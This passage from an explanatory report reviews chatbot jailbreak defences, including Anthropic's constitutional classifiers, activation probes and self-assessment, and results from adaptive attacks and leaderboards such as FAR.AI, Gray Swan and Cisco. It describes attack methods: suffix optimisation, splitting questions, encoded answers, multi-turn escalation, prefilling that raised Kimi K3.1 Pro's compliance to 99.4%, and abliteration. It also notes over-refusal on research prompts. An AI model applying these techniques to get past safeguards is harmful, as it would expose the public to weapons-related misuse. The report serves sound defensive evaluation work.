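2. Have a model with no harmlessness training write requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Translate and paraphrase these texts, add known jailbreak techniques, and have a model generate new attacks.
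4. Fine-tune language models to tell harmful from harmless text, adding ordinary conversations to limit false alarms.

If the policy changes, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data. Damage to the chatbot's other abilities was one of the main objections to adversarial training. Training a classifier heavily on attacks cannot cause this damage because the classifier is a separate model, but a badly trained classifier will block harmless conversations.

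One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer as the chatbot writes it. The output classifier learns from answers labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0) as a whole, by minimising

Σ_t BCE(y, p(y = 1 | first t tokens)) + λ L_next.

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which preserves the classifier's language ability. The classifier thus learns to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the whole answer will be harmful. If its scores for the first four tokens are 0.02, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.97 and the threshold is 0.9, the system stops the answer at the fourth token.

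An output classifier is a useful defence against suffix attacks because GCG does not disguise the model's answer. The suffix may be unreadable, but the attacker wants readable instructions, which the classifier examines. Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that the classifier mitigates.

### How well the 2025 classifiers worked

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its test questions. An estimated 183 people took an active part. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, no one submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's. Nine reports got answers at that level to more than six questions.

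This prototype was unusable as a product because it would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website. The most successful attackers mostly exploited the scoring, either by rewording questions until they sounded harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. Anthropic thinks many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

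Sharma and colleagues then replayed a random tenth of the attackers' prompts to see what each layer contributed.

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None, not even harmlessness training | about 16% |
| Harmlessness training, including refusals | about 14% |
| Harmlessness training and input classifier | 2% |
| Harmlessness training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

On these prompts, harmlessness training prevented about one success in eight, and the classifiers prevented nearly all the rest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to refusal training, because the attackers wrote the prompts to get past a system that included it. Many prompts also changed the question so much that even an unprotected model gave no harmful answer, which is probably why only 16% succeeded against that model. Still, the prompts also had to get past the classifiers, which stopped far more of them.

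An improved version used smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons only. In a test of 5,681 automatically built jailbreak attempts, using techniques left out of the training data, the guarded chatbot blocked 95%, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger effect on questions about chemistry. They also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the earlier version, and no one had spent thousands of hours attacking the improved, usable one.

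### Cheaper screening

Further testing exposed weaknesses in having one classifier read only the prompt and the other only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces scattered through a long prompt, or had the model write its answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. These tricks make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, two attacks of this general type reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Because the loss varied this much, the researchers expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less.

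Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust than the earlier pair of classifiers but used 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, Anthropic added a small classifier that screens every exchange and sends about 10% of them to the larger one. The small classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage only triggers a second check. Anthropic compares this to escalating a request to a manager in *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

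The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's own activations. The chatbot has already calculated these to write its answer, so the probe is almost free. In an example based on the open Gemma 3 models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion. The probe's scores are averaged over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the average is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

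final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of −0.25, so a system with a threshold of zero would let the exchange continue.

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
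| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight test questions, in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. If the first system added roughly 24% to the cost of running a chatbot, as in the 2025 study, the last system would add less than 1%. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design flagged 0.073%, so the improvement over that version is much smaller.

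The savings in computation are clearer than the gain in robustness. Attackers found one high-risk jailbreak against the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate they would have found about 3.7, so the low count could be partly luck. The evidence is stronger for the newer designs as a group. Attackers found eight high-risk jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts on them, where the first system's rate predicts nearly 19, though the attackers and the test questions also changed between rounds.

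No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that defeated either two-stage system. However, outside experts found some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Checking the conversation afterwards

Anthropic's newest method has Claude assess its own conversations (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to add a few tokens.

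On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so misuse that both missed does not lower them.

A false-positive rate of 1% is also high for a system that screens every conversation. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a million conversations contain 1,000 harmful ones, and self-assessment would flag about 780 of those plus nearly 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 7% of the flags would be correct. That would be workable if the flags helped reviewers decide where to look first, but intolerable if each flag blocked a user.

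Self-assessment runs after the model answers, so it detects misuse but does not block it. One reason, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), is that live blocking would have cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a block shows attackers which message triggered it and lets them try again. Silent flags don't give attackers this feedback. According to the same report, the system groups each day's flags by organisation and passes accounts with repeated serious flags to Anthropic's safety team. An attacker with a working jailbreak would still get the first answers, but might lose the account before getting the rest.

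O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a prompt that has fooled the model may also fool its self-assessment, since the same weights produce both. A small separate classifier understands less, but the attacker's prompt hasn't already fooled it. O'Shei gives no measurements, and the self-assessment instruction could break the attacker's framing. The 78% and 94% figures don't settle this, because they cover flagged conversations in general, not successful jailbreaks specifically. Anthropic uses self-assessment as an additional layer and reports that, since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

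### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

Most of the results above depend on how hard the attackers tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences with attacks chosen to suit each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

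| Kind of defence | Example | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Repeating the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% (as low as 1% for fixed attacks) |
| Training on attacks or harmful text | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% (2% for fixed attacks) |
| Separate detectors | Four prompt-injection filters | 71% on one, above 90% on three |
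| Hidden checks | Running the model twice and comparing its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

The attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or people. The researchers usually preferred methods that work directly on text because they found gradient methods unreliable. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. Fixed GCG suffixes are therefore a weak test for a new defence.

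These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence faced its own set of tasks. The automated attackers also had advantages that a chatbot user lacks. For example, the search against the detectors received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which showed whether it was getting closer. Human attackers also broke the detectors, even though they had less feedback.

Nasr and colleagues did not include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers among the 12 defences they tested. Three of the four detectors they tested were small models trained on known attacks, while Anthropic's classifiers are larger and also read the chatbot's answers, so the results do not show that Anthropic's would fail as badly. But they do make a near-zero attack success rate on fixed attacks very weak evidence that any classifier is robust. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem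 either, though Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

### What a transferred suffix must get past

A suffix built on a surrogate is optimised only to make the surrogate begin its answer with an affirmative phrase. To work on a chatbot with input and output classifiers, the suffix must overcome the chatbot's refusal training, get the input classifier to accept a prompt that still contains the harmful request in plain words, and produce an answer that the output classifier does not recognise as harmful. The original search did not optimise for the last two. An attacker could include classifiers in the search, but Anthropic's are private, so the attacker would need surrogates for those as well, and the suffix would still have to transfer to every part of the system.

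How much filters and classifiers add depends on how often they miss the same requests that get past the model's refusals. Suppose a suffix gets past the refusals on 20% of requests, past the input classifier on 10% and past the output classifier on 10%. If the layers failed independently, these rates would multiply, and the attack would succeed on 0.2% of requests. If the same requests got past every layer, it could succeed on as many as 10%.

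Cunningham and colleagues measured this overlap indirectly. On jailbreak attempts, the scores of two classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a classifier and a probe, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also reduced successful attacks much more than combining the two classifiers did. A probe uses the chatbot's internal state and a classifier uses the text, which probably explains why they make different mistakes.

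Layers are more likely to fail together when they check for the same thing. If a harmful question sounds like ordinary chemistry, the model may answer it and both classifiers may let it through, as some of Anthropic's red-teamers found. Layers can also fail together if an attacker can query the complete system many times, because each attempt tests all of them at once. A finished suffix transferred from a surrogate model hasn't been tested against the layers in this way. Open safeguard models are more exposed because attackers can search for suffixes on them directly, as the algorithms written by the AI agents in *Claudini* did.

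Some shared failures come from ordinary software errors and settings rather than machine learning. During the 2025 bounty programme, a software error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found the error. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger lapse. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages, so reviewers had no record to check. Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over the human messages from the affected period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

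## How well do deployed chatbots hold, and how much of that is refusal training?

In 2026 the strongest chatbots withstood every attack in one large independent comparison, while two competitors often failed against attacks that took few resources. None of the headline results from independent testers covers transferred suffix attacks. Most of these results are also for a whole product, so only a few comparisons give any indication of how much refusal training contributes.

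### FAR.AI's comparison

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one fixed method that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field. The FAR.AI team wrote 360 requests across five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical details with little or no legitimate use, without stating a purpose, and the other half were less technical but openly harmful.

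The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 techniques, such as giving the model a persona, encoding the request or sending a fixed follow-up message. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500. To avoid testing every attack on every request, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per field. Attacks that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72 requests in the field.

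| Product | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one field, although the expert had not tailored them to any particular model. The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing products than as prices. FAR.AI also warns in its summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the result for the two stronger products is "not a certificate of safety".

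A product that scored zero could still have many undiscovered jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so that rate would mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. A product that gave harmful answers to half of the requests in a field would also score zero, because the threshold is 75%.

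The scoring probably undercounts jailbreaks too. To count as a jailbreak, an answer had to pass three automated checks, for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. Measured against human readers' judgments, these checks missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. With those error rates, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would be expected to score about 69%, too low to count as universal.

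Timm and colleagues excluded GCG and all other methods that improve an attack by searching against a target, because they judged these searches too resource-intensive to repeat across the whole test. They excluded universal suffixes for the same reason. But they note that search methods can be particularly effective against the most robust products, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did not face the attacks most likely to break them, and their scores don't show how well they resist transferred suffixes.

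### Contests and longer conversations

Gray Swan AI, a red-teaming company, gets its attacks from public competitions and measures how often they work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks each model. These are the results for three models from November 2026.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
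| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker asking about chemical weapons would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts on Astra or about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. These numbers are only a rough guide, because people learn from their failures and some requests are harder than others.

In a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model, so the 2.8% average covers large differences in skill or effort.

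Gray Swan doesn't separate suffixes from other attacks in these figures. Reusing a contest jailbreak on a newer model is a form of transfer attack, but participants developed the jailbreak by attacking the contest's models directly. A suffix optimised on a small open model hasn't been refined against the leading chatbots, so it could succeed much less often.

Researchers at Cisco, the networking company, tested chatbots with conversations that approached the subject of biological weapons gradually. They got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about these weapons, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). Attack success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely.

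Cisco's result is consistent with FAR.AI's finding that Claude Fable 5 had no universal jailbreaks, because a chatbot can fail Cisco's test and pass FAR.AI's. Cisco's researchers could steer each conversation according to the model's answers, while FAR.AI looked for one fixed method that would extract detailed answers to most of the requests in a field.

A model's response to single messages is also a poor guide to its response over a conversation. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) compared the two and found differences in attack success rate ranging from −35 percentage points for Nova Lite to +55 points for Gemini 3 Pro. A transferred suffix normally arrives in a single message, so the success of attacks in long conversations is weak evidence that a suffix would work.

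The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST reports that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits as an agent. This concerns the kinds of help the safeguards permit and doesn't measure their resistance to suffixes. Kimi K3 was less capable than the leading American models, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best of them.

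### With and without filters

The best way to measure how much refusal training contributes is to run the same attacks on the same model with its filters on and off. For a closed model, this usually requires the developer's cooperation. When Anthropic did this in 2025, the classifiers it used as filters stopped far more attacks than harmlessness training did. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, filters likewise made up for weak refusals in one early variant.

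Refusal training can do much more than this in other fields. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused most jailbroken cyberattack requests even without its production safeguards. The share of a chatbot's resistance that comes from refusal training evidently depends on the model, the subject and the attack, so no single percentage would apply to chatbots in general.

Outside testers have to look for indirect signs of how much refusal training contributes. *RefusalBench* sent identical biological research prompts to 19 leading models in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's interface as through others, though this estimate is imprecise, ranging from roughly 6 to 78 after allowing for the similarity of answers from the same model. But 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals had the same reason code, which pointed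 to its safety policy. *RefusalBench* concluded that the refusals were best explained by the route used to access the model, not by its weights.

That is good evidence that something outside the model was producing most of the refusals. It doesn't show that Anthropic's refusal training is weak, because when a filter stops a request first, we can't see how the model would have responded. The prompts were research questions, and a model should answer many of them, so a high refusal rate could reflect over-refusal as well as safety.

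Other comparisons change more than one thing at once. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's hosted version of Kimi K3, which has a filter, and a version hosted elsewhere without one. Only Moonshot's version reasoned before answering. More reasoning can make a model harder to jailbreak, so any difference in robustness can't be credited to the filter alone.

A similar problem affects rankings that mix open and closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), a safety index published on 1 December, tests closed models through their developers' interfaces and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined attacker could get from each, but a closed model may score higher because of its filters, its refusal training or both.

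In FAR.AI's results, the expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In every other field, Grok 4.5 had as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A general improvement in refusals would probably have helped in other fields too, so the developer may have added a biology filter or trained the model specifically on biology requests. The test can't distinguish the two.

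Timm and colleagues link the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent that July. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest products. This fits the explanation, although FAR.AI did not test any of these models without the extra layers.

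### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open models give a clearer view of refusal training because they have fewer external defences. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that closed models typically rely on such defences, while open models must depend mainly on safeguards within the model. Open models also allow prefilling.

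*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's test of prefilling on a model Moonshot introduced in October 2026. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When the researchers supplied the opening of its answer, using the same short text for every request, it complied with up to 99.4%. The method worked in every field they tested.

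Kimi's refusals would have looked almost perfect without the second test. Its training made it very unlikely to start a harmful answer, but gave little protection once one had started. Researchers found the same weakness in Llama 2 in 2024, so it has persisted into a far more capable model.

A suffix, by contrast, has to make the model write such an opening itself, and the text FAR.AI supplied may do more than express agreement. The Kimi result suggests that a suffix that produced a suitable opening would probably lead to a harmful answer. It doesn't show how hard such a suffix would be to find, or whether one found using another model would work.

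Moonshot had also tried to make the model less capable of causing harm. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) also says the model's offensive cyber capabilities were reduced. This safeguard limits how useful the model's help is, but would not necessarily make it refuse. A model can comply with a request for an exploit and still write a bad one, so the 99.4% figure doesn't show that the safeguard failed.

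Neither measure can be strengthened in copies that people have already downloaded. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that one fixed attack string can work on many requests and that the developer can't patch released weights. Attackers can also remove a model's refusals altogether, which *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI, calls the "abliteration" problem. Resistance to suffixes may therefore matter less for open models than for closed ones, where attackers can't use these easier methods.

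### Why a low score on a closed product is ambiguous

The same attack success rate can have different causes. A rate of 1% could come from a model that refuses 99% of the requests and has no filter, or from one that complies with half of them but has a filter that blocks 98% of the resulting answers. Users would see the same result from both products, but the second would be far more dangerous if its filter failed.

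A successful attack is clearer evidence about refusal training than a failed one, because it must have got past every active safeguard, including the refusal training. The universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore direct evidence of weak refusals under those attacks. The absence of such jailbreaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is only evidence that at least one safeguard worked each time, and it may not have been the refusal training.

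Patches against particular strings still make tests hard to interpret, as they did in the later tests of the 2023 suffixes. FAR.AI's researchers rewrote most of the public jailbreaks they used because they expected companies to have patched their models against widely shared prompts. A fair test of suffixes would likewise need ones that the developer had not seen.

An attack success rate also can't be interpreted properly unless the tester says whether account bans applied. Someone who sends thousands of harmful requests may be banned before finding one that works, which protects the product without making the model more robust. If the company exempts a tester's account from bans, the test will measure the model's robustness more accurately but overstate what an ordinary attacker could do.

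The model may change during a test. Claude Fable 5, for example, can switch to a less capable model after some biology questions, so a harmless answer may not have come from Fable 5. Companies can also change the system prompt or the filters without announcing it. Testers may also have to use different settings for different models. FAR.AI first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level and the other models at higher levels, though the lower setting should have made the two strongest products easier to break.

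Counting successes also treats minor and serious failures alike. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the method works and how easy it is to use. The proposal is modelled on the severity ratings for software vulnerabilities. Such grades would make it easier to compare a suffix that occasionally draws out textbook information with a method that reliably provides instructions for a weapon. They would still describe the product as a whole rather than refusal training alone.

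### The demand to block every jailbreak

According to WIRED, the White House demanded in June 2026 that Anthropic block all jailbreaks. No developer can credibly promise this, because nobody can test every possible input. Even the most resistant model in Gray Swan's November contest failed in 0.3% of attempts. A company could more reasonably commit to a maximum success rate on a specified test, or to fixing serious jailbreaks within a set time. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* later reported that restrictions on Fable 5 had ended, and that OpenAI, like Anthropic, was working with the government on "a repeatable process for future model releases".
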